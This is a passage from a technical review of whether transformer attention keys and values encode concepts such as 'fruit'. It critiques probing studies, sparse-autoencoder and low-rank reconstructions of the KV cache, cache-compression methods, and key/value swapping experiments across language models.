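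Singal repeated the distance measurement with three kinds of probe. In DINOv3, the fall from near to far pairs was 0.19 with the bilinear probe, 0.33 with a probe on the products of matching entries, and 0.44 with a small neural network. Singal calls the second probe linear, but unlike the linear probe of Li and colleagues, it multiplies the patches before adding. In DINOv2, the bilinear probe showed the largest fall, at 0.44. All three probes showed a decline in both models, but its size depended on the probe as well as the model. The result of comparing keys with values using only one kind of probe could also depend on which probe was chosen.

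The score xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y has the same form as an attention score before scaling, with W₁ acting as the query matrix and W₂ as the key matrix, but this doesn't mean that any head computes it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for such matches in the queries and keys that heads actually produce.

### Keys and values as image descriptors

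Image researchers have also used keys and values directly as descriptions of what each patch shows. In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues used the keys of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to find matching parts across images. Keys are a natural choice for comparing patches because two patches with similar keys receive similar scores from every query in the head. But as we saw with the re-mixed coordinates, the similarity of two keys can change without changing the model's behaviour, so the method's success depends on the coordinates that DINO's training produced.

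*MaskCLIP* (2022) used CLIP's values to label image regions. CLIP's training aligns one vector for the whole image with the vector of its caption. The image vector is a weighted average of the last attention layer's values, passed through linear maps that are never applied to keys. If we skip the averaging and apply these maps to a single patch's value, the result lies in the same space as the caption vectors, so we can compare it with the vector for "cat" without training a probe.

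Each choice thus suits a different comparison, of patches with one another or with words, and choosing one vector is not evidence that the other lacks the concept. The probes used by Li and colleagues and by Singal learn their own projections and read the patch vectors of the residual stream instead.

### Comparisons in language models

We found no well-controlled comparison of key probes with value probes in a language model. Such a study would train the same probe for the same concept on both keys and values, with matched widths and random-label controls. According to Zhou and colleagues, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues used linear concept probes to study what a text cache retains, which is a different question from how keys compare with values.

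*The Stem Cell Hypothesis* (2021) probed individual heads in two ways. For relations between words, it checked whether a head's strongest attention link connected the right pair. For labels of phrases, it trained a classifier on each head's attended values, which are averages of the values weighted by attention. The two methods were used for different tasks, so their scores cannot be compared. The attended values also depend on the keys, because the keys help determine the attention weights.

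The nearest case is multi-head latent attention, in which the cache keeps one short vector per token and the model computes both keys and values from it. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters. Its shared vector has 128 entries, a quarter as many as the residual vector. They trained linear probes on both vectors, using 12,800 tokens of children's stories and holding back a fifth for validation. The results at layer 12 were as follows.

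| Property | Classes | Shared key-value vector | Residual vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token names a character | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Identity of the token | 32,768 | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position (16 ranges) | 16 | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 32,768 | 19.7% | 40.1% |

S and colleagues conclude that the shared vector keeps content and discards position, which a separate, rotated part of each key supplies. The evidence that it discards position is weaker than they suggest. Position probes reached 21.7% accuracy on the shared vector, which they describe as barely above chance, but chance is 6.25%, and probes on the residual vector reached only 37.2%. The 95.5% accuracy on whether a token names a character means little unless we know how many tokens do. The shared vector is also narrower than the residual vector, which could explain part of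 the gap in token-identity accuracy. Probing the residual vector after reducing it to 128 dimensions would test that.

The experiment cannot separate keys from values, because both come from the shared vector. The eight heads' keys have 48 unrotated entries each, 384 in all, which is enough to determine the shared vector's 128 numbers if the matrix that maps it to the keys has full rank. In that case, the layer's keys together contain everything in the shared vector, and the values add no information.

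### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A common objection to probing is that a probe with enough weights and examples may itself learn to compute the concept. In the example with two signs, a small neural network trained on the joined vector would learn to multiply a by b even if the model never combined them.

A control with random labels measures how much a probe can memorise, so it addresses only part of the objection. Multiplication is a regular rule, and a probe that has learned it will predict ab on new inputs but fail on random labels. It therefore passes the control even though the multiplication takes place in the probe.

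A stricter reply limits the probe to operations available to the model. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) trains a probe with the structure of an attention head to estimate how much information a head could extract from the vectors it receives. By this standard, linear probes suit both keys and values, since the model itself reads both linearly. But the probe can use any direction, while the model is limited to its existing queries and W_O. A good score therefore shows what some head could read, but the model's actual heads may ignore that information.

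Interventions are needed to test whether the model relies on the information a probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components drive a probe's score and which drive the model's output. Disabling the components that matter only to the probe made its score collapse in some settings. The model's answer never changed in three of the four cases reported, and it changed 25% of the time in the fourth. Disabling the components that matter only to the output changed the answer every time and had little effect on the probe's score.

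*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) predicted the cached keys of every head from a single vector taken at layer 8. The predicted keys pointed in nearly the same directions as the real ones and worked almost as well for shortlisting relevant tokens. But when the models attended using a separately predicted key for each token, they retrieved none of the facts planted in the text.

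A finding of no link between what is decodable and what the model uses could come from poor measurement, so Zhou and colleagues checked both of their measures. They trained each image decoder twice from different random starts, and the two versions largely agreed on which regions were decodable, with reliabilities of 0.84 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for InternVL3.5-8B. They also tested their measure of use against the location of the answer. When a region containing the answer text was compared with one that did not contain it, blocking the region with the answer did more harm about 79% of the time in Gemma and 77% in InternVL. The region with the answer was more decodable only 41% and 37% of the time, so the regions that mattered most tended to be less decodable than the rest.

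Attention was a better guide to which image tokens to remove. Zhou and colleagues removed half of an image's tokens and found that choosing those with the least attention did less harm than choosing at random, by 3.61 in log-probability for Gemma and 2.25 for InternVL. This advantage was roughly two to three times that of removing the most decodable tokens. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because they measured it while the model was processing the question, whereas the decoder read a cache computed from the image alone.

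## Rebuilding keys and values from simpler parts and from each other

A probe tests for one labelled concept at a time. We can also study keys and values without first choosing concepts, by trying to rebuild the vectors from simpler parts or from each other. If a few directions are enough to rebuild every key in a head, they are candidates for the features those keys contain. If we can rebuild a token's value from its key, the two vectors share information. Researchers mostly do this to shrink the cache, so they measure how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals and how well the model performs with them. Neither measurement establishes that the rebuilt vectors preserve a particular concept, such as "fruit".

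### A sparse autoencoder for keys

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Address Book*, rebuilt keys and values with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They worked mainly with Yi-6B, a language model whose heads have 128-dimensional keys, and gave each autoencoder 4,096 dictionary entries.

For a key k, the encoder first computes a score for every entry:

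z = ReLU(W_enc (k − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets. A selection step then keeps the K largest scores and sets all the others to zero. The decoder adds up the chosen entries, each multiplied by its score:

k̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries. Training minimises the squared distance between k and k̂. Ma and colleagues trained with K = 32 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then varied K from 1 to 128 without retraining.

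Many sparse autoencoders penalise the sum of the scores instead of selecting the top K. The penalty pushes every score towards zero, so the rebuilt key is too short, and halving a key's length halves its dot product with every query. Selecting the top K avoids the penalty, but the rebuilt keys are still biased, contrary to what Ma and colleagues claim, because leaving out entries also shortens a key. If the rebuilt key's length minimises the squared error, it equals the original length times the cosine similarity of the two keys. At a similarity of 0.81, the rebuilt key is 19% too short.

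### How many entries a key needs

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ma and colleagues report these values:

| Vectors | 8 entries | 16 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B keys, layer 16 | about 0.81 | – |
| Yi-6B keys, layer 30 | over 0.84 | – |
| Yi-6B values, layer 2 | 0.862 | – |
| Yi-6B values, layer 30 | 0.658 | 0.767 |
| Mistral-7B values, layer 30 | 0.728 | 0.808 |

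Ma and colleagues recommend 8 entries for keys and shallow layers, and 16 for values in deep layers. At layer 30 of Yi-6B, the keys are clearly easier to rebuild than the values. But the values at layer 2 are about as easy to rebuild as the keys at layer 16, so the results do not show that values are harder to rebuild in general. A caption in the same paper gives a figure above 0.86 for those layer 16 keys. Ma and colleagues suggest that deep values need more entries because they represent several candidates for the next word at once, but they did not test this.

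The number of entries needed to rebuild a key depends on the dictionary, so a budget of 8 entries does not mean that a key contains eight concepts. To rebuild the key (3, 4) from the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), we need both. If we add the entry (0.6, 0.8), that entry alone is enough, with a score of 5. A dictionary that contained every key the model ever produced would need only one entry per key, but we would learn nothing about concepts from it.

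High cosine similarity can also hide the loss of differences between tokens. Suppose fruits have the key (10, 1) and all other tokens have (10, −1). If we rebuild every key as (10, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.995, but the keys no longer distinguish fruits from other tokens. The shared 10 adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the attention weights. (With rotary encoding, a shared part of the unrotated keys can make scores depend on distance, but it still doesn't separate fruits from other tokens.) The decoder's offset b_dec can supply such a shared part before the autoencoder selects any entries, so some of the 0.81 may come from the offset. Subtracting the average key from both the original and rebuilt keys before comparing them would remove this effect.

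### Running the model on rebuilt keys

Ma and colleagues also put the rebuilt vectors back into the models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The accuracies below are averages of the five test scores they list for each model.

| Model and layer | Perplexity, K = 128 | Perplexity, K = 8 | Accuracy, K = 128 | Accuracy, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, layer 16 | 5.245 | 5.149 | 45.1% | 45.5% |
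| Yi-9B, layer 28 | 5.132 | 5.106 | 45.2% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B, layer 16 | 5.260 | 5.242 | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 22 | 5.301 | 5.272 | 39.5% | 38.7% |

Perplexity was slightly lower with 8 entries in all four models. Ma and colleagues propose that the lower-ranked entries contain noise, which the autoencoder filters out. But they trained the autoencoders on WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on its test portion. A dictionary fitted to that corpus may make keys more like those typical of it, which would help on similar text but not necessarily on other text. On the five other tests, accuracy rose a little for the two Yi models and fell by about a point for Mistral and Llama.

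The comparison also depends on what K = 128 means. Ma and colleagues call it both a dense baseline and a full-rank reconstruction. If it is the output of an autoencoder with 128 active entries, the autoencoder is using four times as many as it did in training. Reducing the active entries to 8 may then remove errors that the autoencoder introduced, and the original model could be better than both versions.

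The results also cover only one layer per model. If the other layers kept their original vectors, they may have compensated for the information lost in that layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can tolerate rough approximations of the keys in one layer, but not that the discarded information is irrelevant to its reasoning.

### The two meanings of "bank"

To find out what the dictionary entries represent, Ma and colleagues looked at which tokens activated them in ten hand-picked texts. In layer 16, two entries responded strongly to words such as "of", "the" and "and", and to commas in computer code. They call these entries a syntactic backbone, although one also responded to "wrote".

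Their main example of a concept in the keys uses two sentences, one about a man who sat on a river bank and watched the water, and one about a man who went to the bank to deposit money. They conclude that the keys in layer 30 separate the two meanings of "bank", and give these activations:

| Sentence | Token | Entry | Score | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | river | 1556 | 8.69 | Location or nature |
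| River | water | 2193 | 7.16 | Liquid or object |
| Money | money | 948 | 9.00 | Finance or value |
| Money | went | 1556 | 8.19 | Action or movement |

None of these activations is at the token "bank". The keys of "water" and "money" could differ even if "bank" had the same key in both sentences. Entry 1556 also has two unrelated labels, which suggests that the labels describe the tokens in the example rather than a stable meaning of the entry. Ma and colleagues name other entries that are active in only one of the sentences, but they attribute the ones active in the money sentence to "deposit" and "money".

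The money sentence is also a poor test because "deposit" and "money" come after "bank". A token's key cannot depend on later tokens, so the key at "bank" can reflect only "He went to the bank". In the other sentence, "river" comes just before "bank" and could affect its key. Contrary to what Ma and colleagues claim, using different entries also does not make the two meanings orthogonal. At most 128 directions can be mutually orthogonal in 128 dimensions, so most pairs among 4,096 entries may well overlap.

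They examined values in layer 16. One entry responded to "bank" in the river sentence, "deposit" in the money sentence, the "X" in "SpaceX" and "system" in "system of government". They take this as a sign that values combine content while keys select between meanings. But the keys in this comparison come from layer 30, so the difference may be due to depth.

A better test would use many sentences that settle the meaning of "bank" before the word appears. We would use half of the sentences to find entries that respond to only one meaning at the token "bank", and check those entries on the other half. We would then remove them from the key and measure whether later tokens attend to "bank" differently, which would show whether the model uses them.

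### Dictionaries for compression

*Lexico*, an earlier compression method, also represents keys and values with dictionary entries, but it has no encoder. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAD-KV*, describe the problem it solves for each key or value x:

minimise ‖x − D y‖² with at most s nonzero entries in y

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, and y holds their scores. *Lexico* picks the entry that best matches x, subtracts its contribution, and picks the entry that best matches what is left. It refits all the scores after each choice and stops when it has s entries. The cache then stores only the indices and scores of the chosen entries.

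Zhu and colleagues tested how well fixed dictionaries trained on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, carry over to other text. On RULER, a benchmark for finding information in long inputs, Qwen3-4B with fixed dictionaries and about 8,000 tokens of context scored 94.5% when it had to find one planted fact, but 29.4% when it had to find several. Letting the dictionaries gain new entries while the model was running raised the scores to 95.5% and 54.0%. These results make it more important to test the dictionaries of Ma and colleagues beyond WikiText.

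*FAD-KV* also adapts the dictionary, but keeps its size fixed. When the dictionary represents a vector poorly, the method scales the part left over to length 1 and uses it to replace an entry that no cached vector uses. The new entry comes from the error on a single vector, so it need not correspond to any property that several tokens share. These replacements can therefore improve how well the dictionary rebuilds vectors without improving how well it represents concepts.

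### Fewer shared directions

A low-rank approximation writes every vector in a group as a combination of the same few directions. For example, the keys of 120 tokens in a head with 128 dimensions form a 120 by 128 table, and a rank-16 approximation builds each key from 16 shared directions. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, finds the directions that keep the most energy, meaning the sum of the squared entries in the table.

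In *SEKV*, Abaskohi, Carenini and colleagues (2026) used such approximations for spans of text that averaged 113 to 131 tokens. In Qwen2.5-14B, 16 directions kept 94.7% of the energy of the keys, recorded before rotation, and 84.8% of the energy of the values. The relative error, which is the square root of the fraction of energy lost, was therefore about 23% for keys and 39% for values. At every rank they tested, the error for values was 1.5 to 2.3 times as large as the error for keys. The error also grew with depth, as Ma and colleagues found for values.

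These results fit the idea that keys are simpler than values, but simplicity depends on the method of approximation. In *EchoKV*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only some dimensions of a layer's keys and values, and predicted the rest from those and from the full cache of an earlier layer. When they predicted only the keys in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, fell significantly as the memory budget shrank, while predicting only the values still worked well.

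Ji and colleagues infer that values have more in common across and within layers than keys do. Their comparison does not establish this, because it measures the quality of the model's answers, not the accuracy of the predicted keys and values. The predicted keys may have been just as accurate as the predicted values, but with errors that harmed the answers more.

### Why errors in keys can do more damage

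Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VFOLD*, found a large difference between keys and values when they merged the caches of neighbouring layers. They grouped the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into pairs, averaged either the keys or the values within each pair, and used the average in both layers. The first 4 and last 128 tokens kept their original vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was as follows.

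| Cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 80.7% |
| Averaged values | 79.5% |
| Averaged keys | 2.7% |

Similarity between neighbouring layers does not seem to explain the difference. Keys and values both had a cosine similarity close to zero across layers, and both scored high on centred kernel alignment, which compares the relations between tokens in each layer and ignores rotations of the coordinates. Verma and colleagues suggest that errors in keys change which tokens a head attends to, and that the softmax amplifies these errors, whereas errors in values enter the output only through a weighted average.

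Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two effects. Let o be a head's weighted average of values for one query, before W_O, and let ô be the same average computed from rebuilt keys and values. Then

‖ô − o‖ ≤ 2 V Q E_k / √d + E_v

Here d is the number of dimensions in a key, Q is an upper limit on the length of the query, and V is an upper limit on the lengths of the rebuilt values. E_k is the largest distance between any key and its rebuilt version, and E_v is the same for values.

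The term E_v appears because attention weights add up to one, so if every value is off by at most E_v, their weighted average is too. An error in a key affects the output through the scores. It changes the dot product with the query by at most Q E_k, and the score by at most Q E_k / √d. The attention weights then change by at most twice this amount in total. Since these weights multiply values of length at most V, the output changes by at most 2 V Q E_k / √d.

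For example, suppose d = 64, Q = 16 and V = 3. An error of 0.1 in the values can change the output by at most 0.1. For the same error in the keys, the bound is 2 × 3 × 16 × 0.1 / 8 = 1.2, twelve times as large.

The effect of a key error can be smaller than the bound, and an error perpendicular to the query has no effect. We also can't use the bound to compare key and value errors in general, because the scale of the keys is arbitrary. Making the keys ten times longer and the queries ten times shorter leaves Q E_k the same, so the size of a key error means little unless we also know the size of the queries.

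Averaging keys might break a model by disrupting heads that must attend to one token among many. Suppose the right token has a score of 8 and a thousand others have a score of 0, so the right token gets 75% of the attention. If we average its key with one that is perpendicular to the query, its score falls to 4 and it gets only 5%. If we instead average its value with an unrelated vector, half of the original value remains in the output, and the unrelated parts of many values may partly cancel out.

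Averaging values can do more harm than the GSM8K result suggests. In that test, the last 128 tokens stayed exact, and they may have included much of the problem and the model's recent working. On RULER with 16,000 tokens, a naive version of *VFOLD* lowered the same model's average score from 92.5% to 79.6%. On a task that asks for the most common words in a list, the score fell from 81.8% to 2.2%. Before averaging, the full version of *VFOLD* changes the coordinates of one layer's values to match the other's and adjusts W_O so that this change does not alter the model's function. With this version, the model scored 91.1% on average and 75.3% on the common-words task. As explained earlier, rotary encoding rules out such a general change of coordinates for keys.

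Abaskohi and colleagues also found that value errors can shrink by the time they reach the attention output. With the number of directions chosen separately for each span, the average error was 0.43 for values but only 0.09 for the attention output on the rebuilt spans. Part of this reduction comes from mixing rebuilt tokens with exact ones. Value errors still mattered for some tasks. Using exact vectors for the rebuilt spans raised scores on a fact-finding test by 3.9 to 4.6 points.

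### Predicting values from keys

We can also try to rebuild one half of the cache from the other. Delgado and colleagues compared several ways to do so in Mistral-7B, giving each the same amount of memory. They predicted a layer's keys from its values, its values from its keys, and both from the keys and values of the previous layer. Predicting values from the same layer's keys best preserved the model's LongBench score.

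The method fits a small two-layer network for each head while the model reads a text. The network takes a token's key, with the rotation undone, and predicts its value. The cache stores the network and exact corrections for the tokens with the largest errors. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B that kept the keys exact and compressed the value cache four-fold, the model retained 98.2% of its original score on RULER and 99.3% on LongBench. A low-rank approximation of the values at the same compression retained 99.3% on RULER and 95.8% on LongBench.

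Llama-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention, so the exact identity between keys and values that Graef and Wasielewski use does not apply. The network trains on the same keys and values that it later has to reproduce, with 300 updates for each text in this test, so it can memorise which value goes with which key. Delgado and colleagues describe this step as overfitting to the current text. Some of the information about the values may therefore be in the network's weights and not in the keys, so the high scores do not establish that real keys contain nearly everything in the values.

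When Delgado and colleagues kept exact corrections for the tokens with the largest errors, the model recovered almost all of its accuracy. With the same number of corrections for randomly chosen tokens, it lost most of that accuracy. So the network predicts many values well enough, but fails on some that the model's accuracy depends on. To measure how well keys alone predict values, one could fit the network to half of the tokens in a text and test it on the other half, without corrections. All occurrences of a repeated token would need to be in the same half.

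Some of the relation seems to carry over from one text to another, because training needed fewer updates when it started from a network trained on other text. But the relation differs strongly between heads. Using one network for all the heads in a layer lowered performance by almost 20 points.

### Models trained to derive keys from values

In a standard transformer, W_K and W_V are separate matrices, and any overlap between keys and values comes from training. Tripathi and colleagues build the overlap into the design. Their models cache a value v and compute the content part of each key as k = vM, where v is a row vector and M is a learned matrix. The content part therefore can't contain any information that isn't in v. A separate short key supplies the position.

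The models had 350 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of web text, and the scores are averages of three runs. The version with 16 dimensions for position averaged 44.35% over five multiple-choice tests, compared with 44.36% for a standard grouped-query model. A model can therefore learn to do without independent content keys and lose little on these tests. They are a fairly weak test of attention, however, because the prompts are short and guessing would score about 30%. They also don't measure how well such a model would find one fact in a long document.

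Tripathi and colleagues first tried using each value directly as its key, but the training loss stayed above that of the grouped-query model. They attribute this to one vector having to serve for both scoring and retrieval. However, the successful version also scores and retrieves the same cached vector, because M can be applied to the query instead of the value. The resulting query is a linear function of the current token's residual vector, just like q, so a model that uses v as its key could learn it directly. M therefore makes new scores possible only if another operation comes between the multiplication by M and the dot product with the query. Rotary encoding was such an operation in the failed version. It rotated fixed pairs of coordinates in v, while M would have let the model learn which combinations of coordinates to rotate. The failure may therefore have come from the rotation,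 or from the way training started, so it is weak evidence that a single vector cannot do both jobs.

### From numerical fidelity to concepts

Only Ma and colleagues try to identify particular concepts, and their feature analysis gives too few examples to establish what the dictionary entries represent. The other results measure either how closely the vectors are reconstructed or how well a model performs with approximate ones. These results constrain claims about where information is stored, but a close reconstruction can lose a concept that a poor one keeps.

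Suppose keys in a 128-dimensional head have a squared length of about 100, and "fruit" adds 1 along some direction while its absence subtracts 1. The concept then accounts for only 1% of the energy, so a rank-16 approximation that keeps 94.7% of the energy could lose it completely. Yet if a query has a component of 20 along that direction, the concept changes the score by 2 × 20 / √128 ≈ 3.5, which makes the attention weight of a fruit token about 34 times that of an otherwise identical token.

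Larger errors can also be harmless. When Abaskohi and colleagues used rank-32 approximations instead of their variable-rank ones, the average error fell from 0.26 to 0.14 for keys and from 0.43 to 0.27 for values, but the model's accuracy was about the same. Delgado and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between reconstruction error and performance.

A predictor may also work well without capturing anything about the subject of a text. Ji and colleagues trained theirs separately on long instructions, short instructions, conversations and general web text, and the LongBench scores were very similar. Ji and colleagues suggest that the predictor mainly learns regularities specific to the model, which could include fixed relations between the model's weight matrices.

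To test whether reconstruction preserves a concept such as "fruit", we could train a probe for it on the original keys and apply the probe, without retraining, to the rebuilt ones. If its accuracy falls, we can train a new probe on the rebuilt keys to find out whether the concept is gone or just encoded differently. The same comparison works for values. We could then run the model with the rebuilt vectors on questions whose answers depend on whether an object is a fruit, to test whether the model can still use the concept.

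## Are keys addresses and values contents?

The names "key" and "value" suggest that a key works like an address, which helps later tokens find the right place in the text, and that a value holds what they find there. On this view, a concept such as "fruit" is in the values, and the keys only help to locate it. The argument for it goes as follows:

1. A key can affect a head's output only by changing the attention weights.
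2. A value can affect the output only through the weighted sum Σ a_i v_i.
3. If a model's answer contains information from earlier text, such as the name "Alice", that information must reach the output of some head.
4. Therefore the information comes from the values, and the keys only determine which values the head reads.

The premises about keys and values follow from the equations of attention, and the third premise holds because only attention moves information between tokens. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the attention weights also shape the output and can carry information themselves.

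### A head with identical values

Suppose every token has the same value u, except for a resting token at the start of the text, whose value is zero. The head's output is then a·u, where a is the total attention weight on the other tokens. Suppose also that the query gives fruits a score of 4, other words a score of −4 and the resting token a score of 0. If a text of 21 words mentions one fruit, a is about 0.98. If it mentions none, a is about 0.28. Later layers can therefore use the length of the output vector to detect whether the text mentions a fruit.

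The values in this head are the same for fruits and non-fruits, so no probe on them could detect the concept. Only the keys distinguish the two, and the model uses that difference. Swapping a fruit's key for a non-fruit's would change the output as predicted, while swapping their values would change nothing.

The head does need the resting token. If all the values were u, the output would be u whatever the keys were, because the attention weights add up to one. More generally, a head can pass on information from its keys whenever the tokens have different values, even if the values have nothing to do with the concept. For example, if each value contained only the token's position, the output would indicate where the fruit is.

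The argument is stronger when there are many possible answers. The output of the head with identical values varies along only one direction, so it can indicate that a fruit is present, but not which of a thousand people owns the red box. To indicate a name through attention weights alone, a model would need many heads or queries, each matching a particular name, so copying the name from a value is simpler.

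### The idea in memory theory

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, use the distinction between addresses and contents to explain human memory as well as machine learning systems. They compare keys to the index of a book, which helps readers find a subject but doesn't explain it. Many older models of memory compare a cue directly with the stored content, so the same vectors have to be used for both finding and storing. With separate keys and values, a system can make its keys easy to tell apart and its values faithful to what they store. If someone parks on a different level of the same garage every day, the values can record how similar the days were, while the keys keep a question about Tuesday from retrieving Monday's memory.

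Gershman and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation. They divided pairs of two-dimensional keys and values into two classes and gave each class a target vector, (0, 1) or (1, 0). The model took one key as its query, compared it with all the keys, and had to output the target for that key's class. During training, the keys of the two classes moved into opposite quadrants, where the softmax could separate them easily, and the values moved towards the targets.

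However, a key's quadrant also reveals its class. The trained keys therefore contain the concept as clearly as the values do, but in a different format. The simulation also trains each key and value as a free vector, whereas in a transformer both come from the same residual vector.

The theory itself allows the match between query and key to be informative. People can often judge whether they know the answer to a question before they can recall it, and Gershman and colleagues suggest that this judgement relies on the match alone, without retrieving a value. The head with identical values detects a fruit in much the same way, using the match between query and key. Gershman and colleagues describe the connections they draw between brains and artificial systems as speculative.

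### Swapping keys and values between prompts

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the address view in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* on seven language models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen2.5 14B, Phi-4 and GPT-NeoX-20B. They expected wrong keys to make a model fail to retrieve an answer, like a person with a word on the tip of the tongue. They expected wrong values to make it find the right place but give the wrong answer, which they call hallucination.

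They took factual and counterfactual prompts from an existing dataset and paired prompts that had a similar structure and the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" would make a simple pair. While the model processed the factual prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other prompt. They stopped the replacement after the first generated token and scored the first word of the answer.

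| Replaced vectors | Result |
|---|---|
| Values | Other prompt's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) of cases |
| Keys | Original answer in about 30–40% of cases, with no shift to the other answer |
| Keys and values | Other prompt's answer in 100% of cases |

Dinh and colleagues conclude that values store content and keys index it. Their result for values is good evidence that the models use information in the values to produce the answer. The other two results are harder to interpret.

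### Why swapping both had to work

Dinh and colleagues' equation for the swap has no layer index, which suggests that they replaced the vectors in every layer, at every position of the prompt. If so, we can predict the result of the joint swap without knowing how the model divides concepts between keys and values.

Suppose both prompts end in "is", at the same position. This last token enters the first layer with the same residual vector in both runs, so it has the same query. If attention uses the Japan prompt's keys and values, its output for this token is the same as in the Japan run. The feed-forward output is then the same too, so the token enters the second layer with the same residual vector as in the Japan run. This repeats in every layer, so the model must give the Japan prompt's answer.

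If the last tokens differ, the final token's residual vector still holds some information from the original prompt, but everything it reads from other tokens comes from the other prompt. The 100% score is therefore mainly a check that the swap worked. The guarantee depends on using the same model for both prompts. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) moved whole caches from fine-tuned models to their base models, and capabilities learned in fine-tuning mostly failed to transfer.

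Dinh and colleagues consider swapping queries equivalent to swapping both keys and values, so they did not swap queries. The two swaps produce the same output from a single attention layer if the roles of the prompts are also exchanged. But the layer adds this output to a different residual stream in each case, one from the France prompt and the other from the Japan prompt. Swapping queries would therefore have been a separate test.

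### What the separate swaps can show

The value swap depends on the prompts having a similar structure. "France" and "Japan" are at the same position, so a head that attends to "France" reads the value of "Japan" after the swap. The swap's success shows that the values carry much of what the model needs to name the other capital, but the keys may contain the same information. In OLMo 2, swapping only the values failed to produce the other answer in about half of the cases, while swapping both keys and values always produced it. The keys therefore mattered in the cases that failed, either because they carried part of the content or because the original keys directed attention to the wrong positions for the new values.

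The drop in accuracy after the key swap is also ambiguous. If the key of "France" marked only the location of the subject, the model should still answer "Paris" with the key of "Japan" in its place. The drop suggests that the keys also differ in ways specific to each prompt. For example, a query for France may not match a key that represents Japan. On this reading, the result is evidence against the idea that keys contain no content.

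But the new keys may also have failed because the queries came from another prompt. The combination may produce attention patterns that never occur in normal use, and the earlier experiment that averaged keys across layers showed that disturbing the keys can badly damage a model's answers. To separate these explanations, we could replace only the key of "France", once with the key of "Japan" and once with the key of "France" from "The currency of France is". If accuracy falls only with the key of "Japan", the difference is probably due to information about the country. We should also measure how each replacement changes the attention weights.

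Swaps that cover several layers may also fail to separate the effects of keys and values, because later layers build on what earlier heads wrote. A value swap in one layer changes later queries and keys, and a key swap changes later values, unless the researchers restore the originals. The original content may therefore not have been intact when Dinh and colleagues swapped the keys.

### Effects that do not add up

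Even in a single layer, the effects of a key swap and a value swap need not add up to the effect of swapping both. Suppose new keys change the attention weights from a_i to a'_i, and new values add e_i to each v_i. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, split the change in the head's weighted sum into three terms:

Σ (a'_i − a_i) v_i + Σ a_i e_i + Σ (a'_i − a_i) e_i

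The terms are the effect of the keys alone, the effect of the values alone, and their interaction. Suppose two tokens in one prompt have attention weights 0.9 and 0.1, and both have the value 0 along the direction that matters. In the other prompt, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the second token has the value 1. Swapping only the keys leaves the output at 0, and swapping only the values raises it to 0.1. Swapping both raises it to 0.9, and the interaction accounts for 0.8 of that. A researcher who ran only the separate swaps would conclude that neither the keys nor the values mattered much.

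Huang and colleagues replaced the keys, the values or both for short spans of text, in single layers of two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured how this changed the difference between two answers' logits (the model's raw output scores) and compared the changes with the formula's predictions. In layer 21 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a label-retrieval task, the average error was 0.108 when they only added the separate effects of keys and values, and 0.008 when they also included the interaction. In that layer, adding the separate effects predicted worse than assuming no effect, on this task and on a sentiment task. They tested only two models from one family, and the effects of editing one span in one layer were small.

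Other researchers have used narrower interventions that avoid some of these problems:

- *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) replaces the content that a token reads while holding the keys, the query and the attention weights fixed, so that the change cannot spread to the weights.
- *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) exchanges the keys of two tokens within the same prompt but leaves their values in place. The model can then follow either the moved keys or the original values, and the keys do not come from a foreign context.
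- *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) replaces the key and value of one token only for the queries that produce the answer, so other tokens still read the originals.
- *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) swaps keys and values together for one span of text in 250 chosen heads. This redirected the model about 77% of the time, or 93% when the values were also doubled, although doubled values are no longer ones that the model produced itself.

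### Removing the keys of keywords

In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues tested whether models use the keys of characteristic words to recall a memorised text. They selected passages from well-known books where each model, given 512 tokens, could reproduce the next 40 word for word. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, their keywords for one model included "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "dinah". They compared their keyword lists with lists from GPT-4o and from an existing method that traces a model's output back to its input tokens.

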